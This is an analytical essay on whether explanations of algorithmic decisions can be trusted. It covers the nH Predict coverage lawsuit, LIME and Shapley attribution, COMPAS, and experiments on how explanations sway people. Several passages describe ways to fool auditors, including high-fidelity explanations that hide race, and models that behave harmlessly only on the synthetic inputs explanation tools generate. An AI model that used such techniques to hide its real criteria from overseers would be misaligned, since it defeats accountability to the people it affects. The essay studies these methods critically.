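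### Where the "90% error rate" comes from

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knows nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. They base this on their claim, made "upon information and belief", that patients who challenge denials win more than 90 per cent of the time in internal appeals or before administrative judges. They also say that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. The 90 per cent figure therefore measures how often appeals succeed and excludes nearly all denials.

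The success rate of appeals reveals little about the denials that nobody appealed. Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and r the share of those appeals that succeed, and count every overturned denial as an error. The error rate for all denials is a × r if every unappealed denial was correct, and a × r + (1 − a) if every one was wrong. With a at 0.002 and r at 0.9, the error rate could be anything from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent.

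The 0.2 per cent is also doubtful. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* takes it from a study of insurance sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that in 2023 Medicare Advantage members appealed about 12 per cent of refused prior authorisations (requests for approval before care begins), and that more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. With 12 and 80 per cent, the same calculation gives an error rate between about 10 and 98 per cent. That range is too wide to be much use as an estimate, but even its lower end would mean more than 300,000 wrong refusals among the 3.2 million that year.

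Appealed denials are probably not typical. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so the success rate of appeals would overstate how often denials would be overturned if everyone appealed. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, and some of them have the strongest cases. An appeal can also succeed because a doctor sends records the insurer had not seen.

A high rate of successful appeals doesn't show that software was at fault, either. According to the newsletter, federal investigators found that insurers reversed about 95 per cent of appealed denials of skilled nursing stays, and 97 per cent of those that naviHealth had processed. These rates are a serious criticism of how insurers review nursing home care, but the small gap between them gives little reason to single out naviHealth, let alone its algorithm.

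The error rate of nH Predict would be a different quantity, which is how often its estimates miss by more than some number of days. This is hard to measure. If a patient goes home on day 14 because her insurer stopped paying on the predicted day, the prediction will look perfect in the records.

The named plaintiffs had mixed results on appeal. UnitedHealth admits that it refused Darlene Buckner a nursing home stay in November 2023 and that her appeal succeeded three days later. It also states that Frank Perry received a notice ending his coverage on 10 May 2023, won a reversal on 13 May, and received another notice on 15 May. His two appeals against the second notice failed. The plaintiffs allege that the company punishes successful appeals by immediately restarting the process, which UnitedHealth denies. Perry's dates fit the allegation, but they would also fit a real change in his condition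 or a second review with better records.

### What the insurers reply

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a planning tool and that doctors decide coverage. A coordinator who knows roughly when a patient will go home, and what she will need there, can arrange home care, order safety equipment or look for another place for her to live. The company told the Minnesota Star Tribune that the tool helps patients, families and caregivers plan the next step in care (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). Regular reviews are a normal part of Medicare, and the government expects private plans to control unnecessary use of services.

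UnitedHealth Group states that only medical directors refuse coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient's case without relying on nH Predict. New medical directors get eight to twelve weeks of training, which includes practice in applying those criteria. The company also says coordinators have not used the tool for any part of prior authorisation since May 2023. If so, software of this kind played no part in Buckner's refusal that November, and the people who issued it made the mistake themselves, or at least decided without all the facts.

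This account is coherent, and its claim that the tool is useful is plausible, since discharge planning does require a guess about dates. But a doctor's signature on a denial is little evidence of how the doctor reached it. In a separate lawsuit against Cigna, the plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second. If that is true, a physician formally made every decision but had no time to read a file. Cigna says it never uses AI to deny claims or care. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a class action with allegations very similar to those in *Lokken*. Both cases remain unresolved.

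### Can software shape denials without issuing them?

UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter calls this kind of statement technically true. She argues that software approves simple requests automatically and sends the rest to clinicians, so "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Sutter works for Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors and so has an interest in fewer denials, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

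Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. Its software approves 800 at once and sends the other 200 to doctors, who refuse 50. The 800 were never at risk of refusal, even if some were no stronger than the 50 refused. A patient whose request was refused might receive a letter saying that her treatment was not medically necessary. That could be the doctor's honest reason, and it could even be correct, but it would not explain why a doctor examined her request and not her neighbour's identical one. Omitting that explanation would not make the letter false, but she would need it to argue that the insurer had treated her unequally.

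Several states regulate automated denials, mostly by restricting who can make the final decision. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only licensed physicians and other qualified professionals to issue denials on medical grounds, and forbids insurers' software from basing a determination solely on group data. A Texas law passed in 2025 bars automated systems from making an adverse determination, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial on medical grounds individually, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation. These laws are less clear about software that only chooses a review date or decides which files a doctor sees. They may also do little for Medicare Advantage members, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans. The Trump administration is also trying to override state regulation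 of AI more broadly.

### What evidence would settle the matter

Data on how often payment continues past the predicted date, and for how long, would help show whether doctors judge each case separately. Patients recover at different speeds, so if payment almost always stopped within a day of the estimate, separate judgment would be hard to believe. The company could still answer that the tool predicts well. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give medical directors identical files with different estimates, say 14 days in one version and 21 in the other, and count how many in each group ended coverage on day 14. If the estimate made no difference, that would largely vindicate UnitedHealth's account of how its doctors decide. Researchers would have to test the coordinators' choice of review dates separately.

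The magistrate judge's order cites *Refusal of Recovery*, a 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, as confirming that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is one of the few findings by an official body, but UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth's coordinators, doctors and procedures at the same time as its software, and any of these could have caused the increase.

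If coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, a sudden fall in refusals afterward would suggest that the tool had contributed to them. Rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals would also be a useful comparison, because naviHealth manages stays there without the tool. If denials rose just as much in those hospitals, the tool would be a less likely cause. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused the plaintiffs' request for documents about practices at these facilities because the tool is not used there.

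The court also did not require UnitedHealth to produce the tool's source code and data. The data would help show whether the estimates reflect what patients needed or only how long they stayed. The code matters less here, since it could show how nH Predict arrived at 16.6 days but not what a doctor did after reading the number. The doctors' notes, review schedules, staff evaluations and disciplinary records are more likely to show that. The company must produce the evaluations and disciplinary records for coordinators and medical directors back to November 2017.

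## Why can an explanation match a model's decisions and still name the wrong criterion?

Much of the argument over nH Predict is about what outsiders can infer from decisions, such as ending payments close to the day the software predicted. This kind of inference has a mathematical limit, because an explanation can match every decision a system has made and still cite a feature the system never used.

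### Two rules that always agree

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, use a small example to prove that an explanation can match a model's decisions and still name the wrong criterion. A model receives two numbers about each person, x1 and x2, and outputs 1 if x2 is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The explanation its users see applies the same test to x1 instead. In the data, x1 and x2 are equal for everyone, so both rules give the same outputs.

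The proof measures the disagreement between an explanation E and a black box B as

L(E, B) = the average over the data of ℓ(E(x), B(x)),

where ℓ is 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Fidelity is 1 − L(E, B). Because x1 always equals x2, the outputs never differ, so L is 0 and the explanation has perfect fidelity. Yet it cites a feature that has no effect on the model's output and leaves out the only feature that does. The formula misses the error because it averages over the people in the data, and none of them has an x1 that differs from x2.

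In a hypothetical company town, every worker gets a house on the day he starts his job, so he has lived at his current address for as long as he has held the job. The local bank's model approves loans for people who have lived at their address for at least five years, but the bank tells applicants that it looks for five years in the job. Nobody could refute this explanation from the bank's records, because both criteria lead to the same decisions. Then a man with ten years in the job moves house and applies for a loan a month later. The bank's explanation implies that he will get it, but the model turns him down.

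Which of two identical features a model uses can matter to an applicant. If he believes that only his job counts, he will think it safe to move house before he applies. The law may also allow a lender to consider one of the features and forbid the other. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the bank's decisions about workers who never move.

Real features are seldom exact copies of each other, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also show more generally that a misleading explanation with high fidelity exists whenever the other features contain enough information to reconstruct the one it leaves out. For instance, a bank that wanted to hide its use of postcodes could probably imitate its model well using incomes, rents and commuting times, because together these reveal roughly where a person lives.

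They also put a bound on how bad the imitation can be. Suppose the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the bank's model in 2 per cent of cases. The best substitute model without postcodes disagrees with the original in 3 per cent, and having to explain that substitute without postcodes adds 1 per cent of disagreement. There is then an explanation without postcodes that disagrees with the bank's model in at most

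2 + (2 × 3) + 1 = 9 per cent

of cases, so its fidelity is at least 91 per cent. The errors add up like this because two models can disagree about a person only if at least one of them also disagrees with any third model. The 3 per cent counts twice because the proof goes from the original model to the substitute and back.

Neither result shows that ordinary explanation software makes this mistake. Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately produced misleading explanations for an experiment with legal experts. Whether standard tools make the mistake by accident depends on how they treat correlated features.

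### How LIME treats identical features

LIME, the tool that fits a small equation to a black box's behaviour around one case, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The software first makes a large number of altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a document. It runs the black box on each copy and records the output. It then gives each copy z a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original x:

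π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the two, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Finally, the software fits a linear equation g, usually limited to a few features, that minimizes the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f is the black box. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

LIME can reveal a criterion that people would not have guessed. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that classified online messages as being about atheism or Christianity, with 94 per cent accuracy on messages not used in training. For one message, LIME gave large weights to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. Without the explanation, the program's accuracy would have seemed a good reason to trust it.

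The altered copies are what allow LIME to distinguish between identical features. Suppose an analyst skips that step and fits an equation to the real records of the company town. To keep the algebra simple, let the bank's model output a score equal to x2, the years at the address, and let x1 be the years in the job. The equation

g = a·x1 + b·x2

reproduces every score perfectly as long as a + b = 1. An equation with only the job in it fits as well as one with only the address, and so does any mixture. The records contain nothing that favours one over another, so the analyst will get whichever equation the fitting method happens to prefer. But if the software invents a worker with ten years in the job and none at the address, the model gives him a score of 0, and only a = 0 fits.

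Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that this works in general for LIME's default version for tables of data. That version draws a new value for each feature separately, which breaks any link between features. If the model does not use a feature, the feature's weight in the explanation is zero, apart from random error that shrinks as the number of altered copies grows. The proof assumes that every feature is continuous and that the user has not asked LIME to select a few features in advance. Under those conditions, LIME's explanations to the bank's applicants would not list their jobs as a factor.

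LIME can mislead in other ways. Garreau and von Luxburg found that it produces artefacts when the black box divides people into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, as decision trees do. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), shows that changing one of LIME's settings can make important features disappear from the explanation. The explanation then omits a real criterion but does not invent a false one. LIME's creators, Ribeiro and colleagues, acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even for inputs similar to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. LIME's list of the patches that mattered in a picture also cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", because the colour is in all of them.

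### How Shapley values can credit an unused feature

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper in game theory about how to divide a group's earnings among its members. Imagine that the members join one at a time, and record how much the earnings rise when each one joins. The increase depends on who is already there, so the method averages it over every possible order. For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

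φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is the set of features that come before i in the order and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The features' values add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output.

The formula doesn't say what v(S) should be when some features are unknown, and most models cannot run with blanks in their input. One solution is to average the output over people who have the same known values as this person:

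v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

This is the conditional version. The interventional version keeps the person's known values and fills in the rest with values from the whole population, whether or not they go together:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

In a simple example, a model outputs the feature x1 and never uses a second feature, x2, which is a perfect copy of x1. Both features have an average of 0, and both are 1 for the person in question. When neither feature is known, the expected output is 0. When only x2 is known, the conditional version averages the output over people whose x2 is 1. Their x1 is also 1, so the expected output is 1. The interventional version sets x2 to 1 but draws x1 from everyone, so the expected output stays at 0.

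| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Expected output, only x1 known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, only x2 known | 1 | 0 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of x1** | **0.5** | **1** |
| **Shapley value of x2** | **0.5** | **0** |

The two features can be added in only two orders. If x1 comes first, it raises the expected output from 0 to 1 in both versions, and x2 adds nothing. If x2 comes first, the conditional version gives x2 the whole increase, while the interventional version gives it all to x1. The last two rows show the averages. The conditional version gives half the credit to x2, even though deleting x2 from the model would not change any output.

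This example simplifies one from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). In the original example, each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average output is a half. For a person with a 1, the conditional version assigns a quarter each to x1 and x2.

The result is surprising because supporters of Shapley values often recommend them for their mathematical guarantees, including that a player who never adds anything gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues point out that this guarantee still holds for the game, but not for the model. In the conditional game, x2 adds something even if the model ignores it, because anyone who knows x2 can work out x1.

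The credit also depends on how many copies the analyst includes. With a second copy, x3, the conditional version splits the credit equally among the three features, so x1's share falls from 0.5 to 0.33 although the model is the same. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) makes the same argument with a model that uses both a feature and its duplicate. It warns that if one of the two is a sensitive characteristic, two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different numbers.

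The effect occurs in real data too. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. Of the ten features, the model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, but the other seven still had nonzero conditional Shapley values.

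Exact measurements can make the problem much worse. If nobody else in the data has exactly this patient's blood pressure, knowing her blood pressure is enough to identify her and therefore to know the model's output. The same is true of her body mass index and every other feature whose value is unique to her. Whichever feature comes first in the order then gets all the credit, so averaged over all the orders, every feature gets an equal share. Sundararajan and Najmi note that a tiny amount of random noise would make every value unique and produce this result for all ten features, so seven tenths of the credit would go to features the model did not use. An analyst can reduce the problem by treating similar values as equal, but it is unclear how similar they should be.

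### Which Shapley values describe the model?

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is right in principle. A model's inputs cause its output, so the way to find out whether an input matters is to change it and see whether the output changes. This requires no theory about how the features affect one another in the outside world. A worker's job may have determined his address, but the bank's computer will accept any combination of the two.

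The choice matters for fairness. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine an analyst who must check that a model doesn't use a certain feature. The model doesn't use it, but the conditional version still assigns it credit, so the analyst wrongly concludes that the model is sensitive to it.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues think that each version has its uses. They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. They left out body mass index. The interventional version gave it no credit, but the conditional version gave it some because it is correlated with features that the model used. They suggest that this could be an advantage when a developer has excluded a sensitive feature, such as race, but the model still depends on it indirectly through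 a proxy. They admit that simply measuring the correlations would also reveal the proxy.

Their best case for conditional Shapley values comes from biology. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model used a fitting method that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, even if one of those is the true cause. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional ones. This makes the conditional version more useful to a researcher deciding which genes to test next, who has little interest in which ones a particular model used.

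For lending, however, Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional version. They trained a model on data from the loan company LendingClub to predict default, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. They then set the top ten features to the population average one at a time. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was close to inevitable. In a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is

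φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its average. That is exactly how much the model's output changes when one sets the feature to its average, so no other ranking could have done better. Janzing and colleagues ran experiments that have a similar weakness. They compared both versions with the "true" contributions of features in linear models, but defined the true contribution by the same formula. The experiments illustrate the difference between the versions well enough, but the case for intervention has to depend on the argument about causes.

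That argument seems right when the question is which criteria a system used. Conditional values instead measure how much you learn about the output by learning a feature's value. In the company town, you could learn a great deal about who gets a loan from applicants' years in the job, and a bank could truthfully say so. The explanation would be false only if the bank said that the model had used that information.

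The interventional version also has a serious drawback, because it fills in features without considering which values occur together. It may run a hospital's model on an imaginary patient with forty hospital visits and no bills. Kumar and colleagues object that the model has learned nothing about such patients, yet its outputs for them still affect the explanation of a real patient. Developers could exploit this to make a discriminatory model appear fair. Kumar and colleagues cite a demonstration in which researchers built models that made discriminatory decisions on realistic cases but gave harmless outputs for the artificial cases that the explanation software generated.

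Whether people get conditional or interventional values depends on their software. The popular package SHAP is based in theory on conditional values, but its general-purpose tool, KernelSHAP, treats features as independent to save computation, so its results are close to interventional values. TreeSHAP estimates conditional values for models made of decision trees. According to Kumar and colleagues, it still gives no credit to features the model doesn't use, because the trees contain no information about them. Unused features are most likely to get credit when people choose software that accounts for correlations more carefully, such as the R package SHAPR. Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper partly to discourage such improvements.

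*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes this choice as a source of controversy. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, which features of real people seldom are. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and want researchers who publish attributions to report the ones they made. If a report doesn't include how the software filled in the missing features, readers can't tell from a list of Shapley values whether the model used the top feature.

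### Many objectives can fit the same decisions

An analyst can find out which features a model uses by changing one input at a time, but this doesn't reveal the model's objective. Without access to the developer's records, the analyst has to infer the objective from the model's behaviour, and many objectives may fit that behaviour.

Ng and Russell described the general difficulty in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They wanted to work out an agent's reward, which is the quantity its behaviour maximises, by observing what it does. A reward is consistent with the behaviour if

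total reward from the observed behaviour ≥ total reward from any alternative.

Many different rewards usually make an agent's observed behaviour optimal. A reward that is the same whatever happens always does, because no behaviour is then better than any other. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell had to add assumptions, such as a preference for rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. That preference selects a reward, but it is not evidence about what anyone built into the agent.

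A hospital's selection software is simpler than these agents because it scores patients and doesn't plan a series of actions, but an outsider who sees only its choices has the same problem. Suppose the software selects every patient with predicted spending above 8,000 dollars, while the vendor says it selects every patient with at least four chronic conditions. The two rules agree on 970 of the hospital's 1,000 patients, so the vendor's rule, used as a model of the software, has 97 per cent fidelity. An auditor who checks that rule against the software's decisions for 20 patients chosen at random has about a 54 per cent chance of finding no disagreement.

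The two rules differ only for the other 30 patients. Some of them, like patient A in the earlier example, are very ill but spend little. Others are fairly healthy but have high predicted spending, such as a woman in early pregnancy who has no chronic illness but whose delivery is likely to be expensive, or someone whose single condition is controlled by a very expensive drug. If the software selects these two and passes over a poor man with six diagnoses, the vendor's claim is wrong about all three.

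Even then, the auditor would not know that the model was trained to predict spending. A model trained to predict illness from insurance claims might also give the poor man a low score, because doctors diagnose fewer conditions in people they rarely see. The auditor therefore cannot tell from his case whether the model predicts spending or predicts illness inaccurately. The pregnant woman is better evidence, since even an inaccurate model of chronic illness would be unlikely to rank her highly. But a model trained to predict days in hospital might also select her.

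Well-chosen cases can rule out particular objectives, but they never narrow the possibilities to one. Obermeyer and colleagues did not face this problem because they had the developer's training target.

### COMPAS and the model its critics fitted

Critics of a system can misdescribe it just as its sellers can. The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's chance of a new arrest. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and accused the tool of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica could not inspect the formula, which is a trade secret, so its reporters fitted their own model, which used race, age, sex, criminal record and later arrests to predict whether a defendant would get a higher score. With the other factors held constant, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than White defendants to get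 a higher score.

COMPAS may not give people extra points for being Black, even if an explanation of its predictions relies on race. Rudin (2018) explains why in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, an early version of the paper cited above. Most tools that predict new arrests use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in all the datasets she has worked with, so a surrogate that relied on race could reproduce such a tool's predictions fairly accurately. It would then attribute to race what the tool had calculated from age and past convictions. Rudin thinks this is possibly the main flaw that criminologists found in ProPublica's analysis.

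A surrogate model can name the wrong criterion even when it includes age, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a tool gives 8 points to every 27-year-old and 4 points to every 43-year-old, and uses nothing else. In one county, three quarters of the Black defendants are 27 and a quarter are 43, while the proportions are reversed among White defendants. The average score is therefore 7 points for Black defendants and 5 for White defendants. A reporter fits a surrogate that includes race but records age only as "25 to 45". Since every defendant is in that age group, only race can account for the gap, and the surrogate's estimate for being Black is 2 extra points. If the reporter had used exact ages, the estimated effect of race would have been zero.

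Rudin, Wang and Coker made this kind of argument about the real COMPAS scores in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). They tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS from the Florida data and found that the score did not seem to depend linearly on age, although the tool's creator had said it did. After they subtracted a nonlinear effect of age, the score no longer appeared to depend on race except through age and criminal history. ProPublica's model had relied on assumptions about age that the data contradicted.

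They showed that ProPublica's model is not good evidence that race is in the COMPAS formula, but they did not show that COMPAS does not use race. They could not see the formula either, so a reconstruction without race is open to the same doubt as one with it. COMPAS may also draw on more than 130 factors, and Rudin notes that these might include information about a person's social and economic circumstances, which could be correlated with race.

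ProPublica also found that, among defendants with no new arrest within two years, 45 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of White defendants. Calculating these rates requires only each person's score, race and later arrests. The finding therefore holds whichever criteria COMPAS used to produce the scores, and the criticism of the fitted model does not affect it.

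The error rates alone do not show what caused the difference, and people disagree about whether they show unfairness. The company that sold COMPAS replied that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be arrested again, whatever their race. This property is called calibration, and the hospital algorithm had it for cost. If one group is rearrested more often than the other, a tool calibrated in this way will generally also have unequal error rates. ProPublica and the company could therefore both be right about the numbers, and neither needed to know what was in the formula to calculate them.

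## How easily do such explanations mislead people?

An explanation that cites the wrong criterion does most of its harm when people believe it. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that such an explanation can match every decision. They also tested whether one would lead law students to trust a model that could advise judges on bail.

### A bail model with race and gender left out of the explanation

By law, a US judge should release defendants before trial unless the judge believes they will flee or commit another crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani had records of about 32,000 released defendants, with 37 features for each. They showed the list of features to 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and asked which ones a model should use and which it should leave out. The students most often chose earlier jail terms and missed court dates as features to use, and race and gender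 as features to leave out.

The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring jail terms and missed court dates. One of its rules classed Black men who paid no rent as risky. They wrote the model as a short list of if-then rules so they could show it directly to some of the students. The others saw one of three explanations, which were also lists of rules. Each of the 41 students said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

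| What the students saw | Names race and gender | Names jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The three explanations imitated the model about equally well, so fidelity cannot explain the gap. The students' comments suggest that they mainly looked for race and gender. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the explanations were correlational, not causal. A careful reader could have concluded from this warning that the model might still use race, yet most students trusted an explanation that left race out.

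The second explanation cited two respectable criteria that the model never used, but it persuaded almost nobody because it also cited race and gender. Most of the effect therefore came from leaving out the real criteria. Adding jail terms and missed court dates to an explanation without race may have raised trust from 70 to 88 per cent, but with about ten students in each group, that difference is only one or two people. The experiment is good evidence that omitting an objectionable criterion misleads people, but much weaker evidence that citing an invented one does.

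The gap between 10 and 70 per cent is too large to be due to chance, even in groups this small. But the researchers had tailored the explanations to preferences the same students had stated. The students also answered a hypothetical question about a single page of rules, whereas a court buying such a model could ask for much more.

The other six students could question the model through interactive software, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. This is encouraging, but with so few students the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 64 per cent. The software also showed students rules that used race when they asked about race, which a company with something to hide might not allow.

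### Do readers check a reason against the model or against their own beliefs?

The law students could compare an explanation with their idea of a good bail decision, but not with the model. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) gave participants some information for both comparisons. They showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students images, each with a highlighted area that had supposedly determined a model's classification. Each explanation also came with a score between 0 and 1 for its faithfulness, and the researchers explained beforehand how to read it.

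The models were imaginary, and the researchers drew the highlights themselves. They assigned scores that were either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05, and separately varied whether the highlight fell on the part of the image an expert would look at. They told participants that every model was 97 per cent accurate, then asked them to rate each one from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

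If an explanation's faithfulness score is close to zero, the highlight reveals almost nothing about the model, so a careful reader should ignore where it falls. Yet when the doctors judged chest X-rays with low-scoring explanations, their ratings were 1.11 points higher if the highlight fell on the medically relevant area. When the score was high, the difference was 1.81 points, which is reasonable because a faithful explanation that points to an irrelevant part of the X-ray is a good reason to reject a model. The doctors seem to have taken some account of faithfulness, though not enough. One wrote that the heat map was "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness score.

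People without medical training also make this mistake. In one study, researchers taught students to tell male monarch butterflies from female ones. The students then rated models with low-scoring explanations 1.05 points higher if the highlight fell on the correct part of the wing.

Han and colleagues also conclude that people without the relevant knowledge rely on the faithfulness score instead, but the evidence for this is weak. Only one of the four comparisons that tested it was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and neither of the two with X-rays was.

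In *Trust Me on This* (2026), an experiment with AI systems that look up documents before answering, participants' comments also showed that what they already knew strongly affected their trust. Some ignored the explanations when they felt sure of the topic. Such knowledge can help people spot a wrong answer, but it does little to help them spot a false account of how a system works. A nurse who believes that the sickest patients should come first won't find it odd when a vendor claims that its software ranks patients by how sick they are, even if it ranks them by cost.

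### Can an explanation warn doctors about a biased model?

In a trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations that were supposed to reveal a model's faults, unlike the explanations described so far, which hid them. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, US regulators had called for AI in health care to be explainable so that clinicians could review its reasoning.

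The trial involved 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays and test results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each clinician judged two cases without help and six with a model's predictions, three of which came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Another was biased toward diagnosing heart failure in overweight patients, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

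Without help, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps therefore recovered only about 2 of the lost points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2. Given that range, heat maps could undo more than half of the loss, but they are unlikely to undo all of it.

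For patients over 80, the heat maps highlighted signs such as low bone density. This was a fair clue that the model was using age, but a heat map can only mark a place on an X-ray, so the clinician had to work out that the model was estimating age from the bones and diagnosing pneumonia from age. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both an explanation and what it is communicating. A sentence such as "this patient's age raised the estimate" might have worked better, but the trial tested only heat maps.

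The clinicians were also judging written cases rather than treating patients. But the trial measured their diagnoses, while the experiments on bail and butterflies measured what people said about a model.

### Does any reason at all increase trust?

People might accept an explanation without considering its content. The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues proposed something like this in 1978, after finding that people would put up with a small inconvenience when given an excuse that contained no information. They called such excuses "placebic", and later researchers have tested placebo explanations of AI. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a study by Eiband and colleagues of a system that recommended healthy choices. Empty explanations increased people's reported trust in the system as much as real ones did.

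Shymanski and colleagues ran their own experiment with 189 people, who had to choose the best age for imaginary retirees to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. In ten practice rounds, everyone saw the correct answer after choosing. One third also received an explanation based on how the best age is calculated, one third received a placebo explanation that added no information, and the rest received none. All participants then answered ten more questions without help, for money.

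People given real explanations made smaller errors than the placebo group and earned more than either of the other groups. The placebo group did no better than the group without explanations. Yet people rated the real and placebo explanations as equally satisfying. A company that relied on a satisfaction survey would not have noticed that the placebo explanations didn't help.

People may not accept just any reason. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu in which placebo explanations increased trust only if people thought a human had given them, and one by Nourani and colleagues in which meaningful and meaningless heat maps affected people's confidence differently.

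Even real explanations do not always increase reported trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), all three formats tested raised scores on a trust questionnaire, though explanations in the form of rules raised them only from 56.4 to 59.9 points. But in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations lowered reported trust in a classifier that was 97 per cent accurate. They made no difference for one that was only 3 per cent accurate, which people distrusted anyway. A system's obvious mistakes may outweigh anything an explanation adds, but a loan applicant sees only one decision and so cannot judge the system by its past mistakes.

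Reported trust can also differ from what people do, and fewer placebo experiments have measured decisions. In one that did, Pias and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when it came with a placebo explanation than when it came with none. These experiments used empty explanations rather than false ones, so they provide only indirect evidence about false explanations. They do show that greater trust after an explanation doesn't mean anyone has assessed it.

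### Why persuasive explanations can look helpful

If an explanation makes people accept an AI's advice more often, whether or not the advice is good, the effect on their accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Let p be the share of cases in which it is right. Suppose the explanation raises acceptance of right advice by r percentage points and of wrong advice by w points. For yes-or-no questions, where rejecting wrong advice means giving the right answer, accuracy changes by

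p × r − (1 − p) × w.

An explanation that makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong, does not help them tell good advice from bad. It still raises their accuracy by 8 points if the AI is right 90 per cent of the time. If the AI is right half the time, their accuracy does not change, and if it is right 30 per cent of the time, their accuracy falls by 4 points. In an experiment with a very accurate AI, an explanation that is merely persuasive will therefore look beneficial.

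Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier studies which reported that explanations made people more accurate. In each study, the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, for instance, people were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time.

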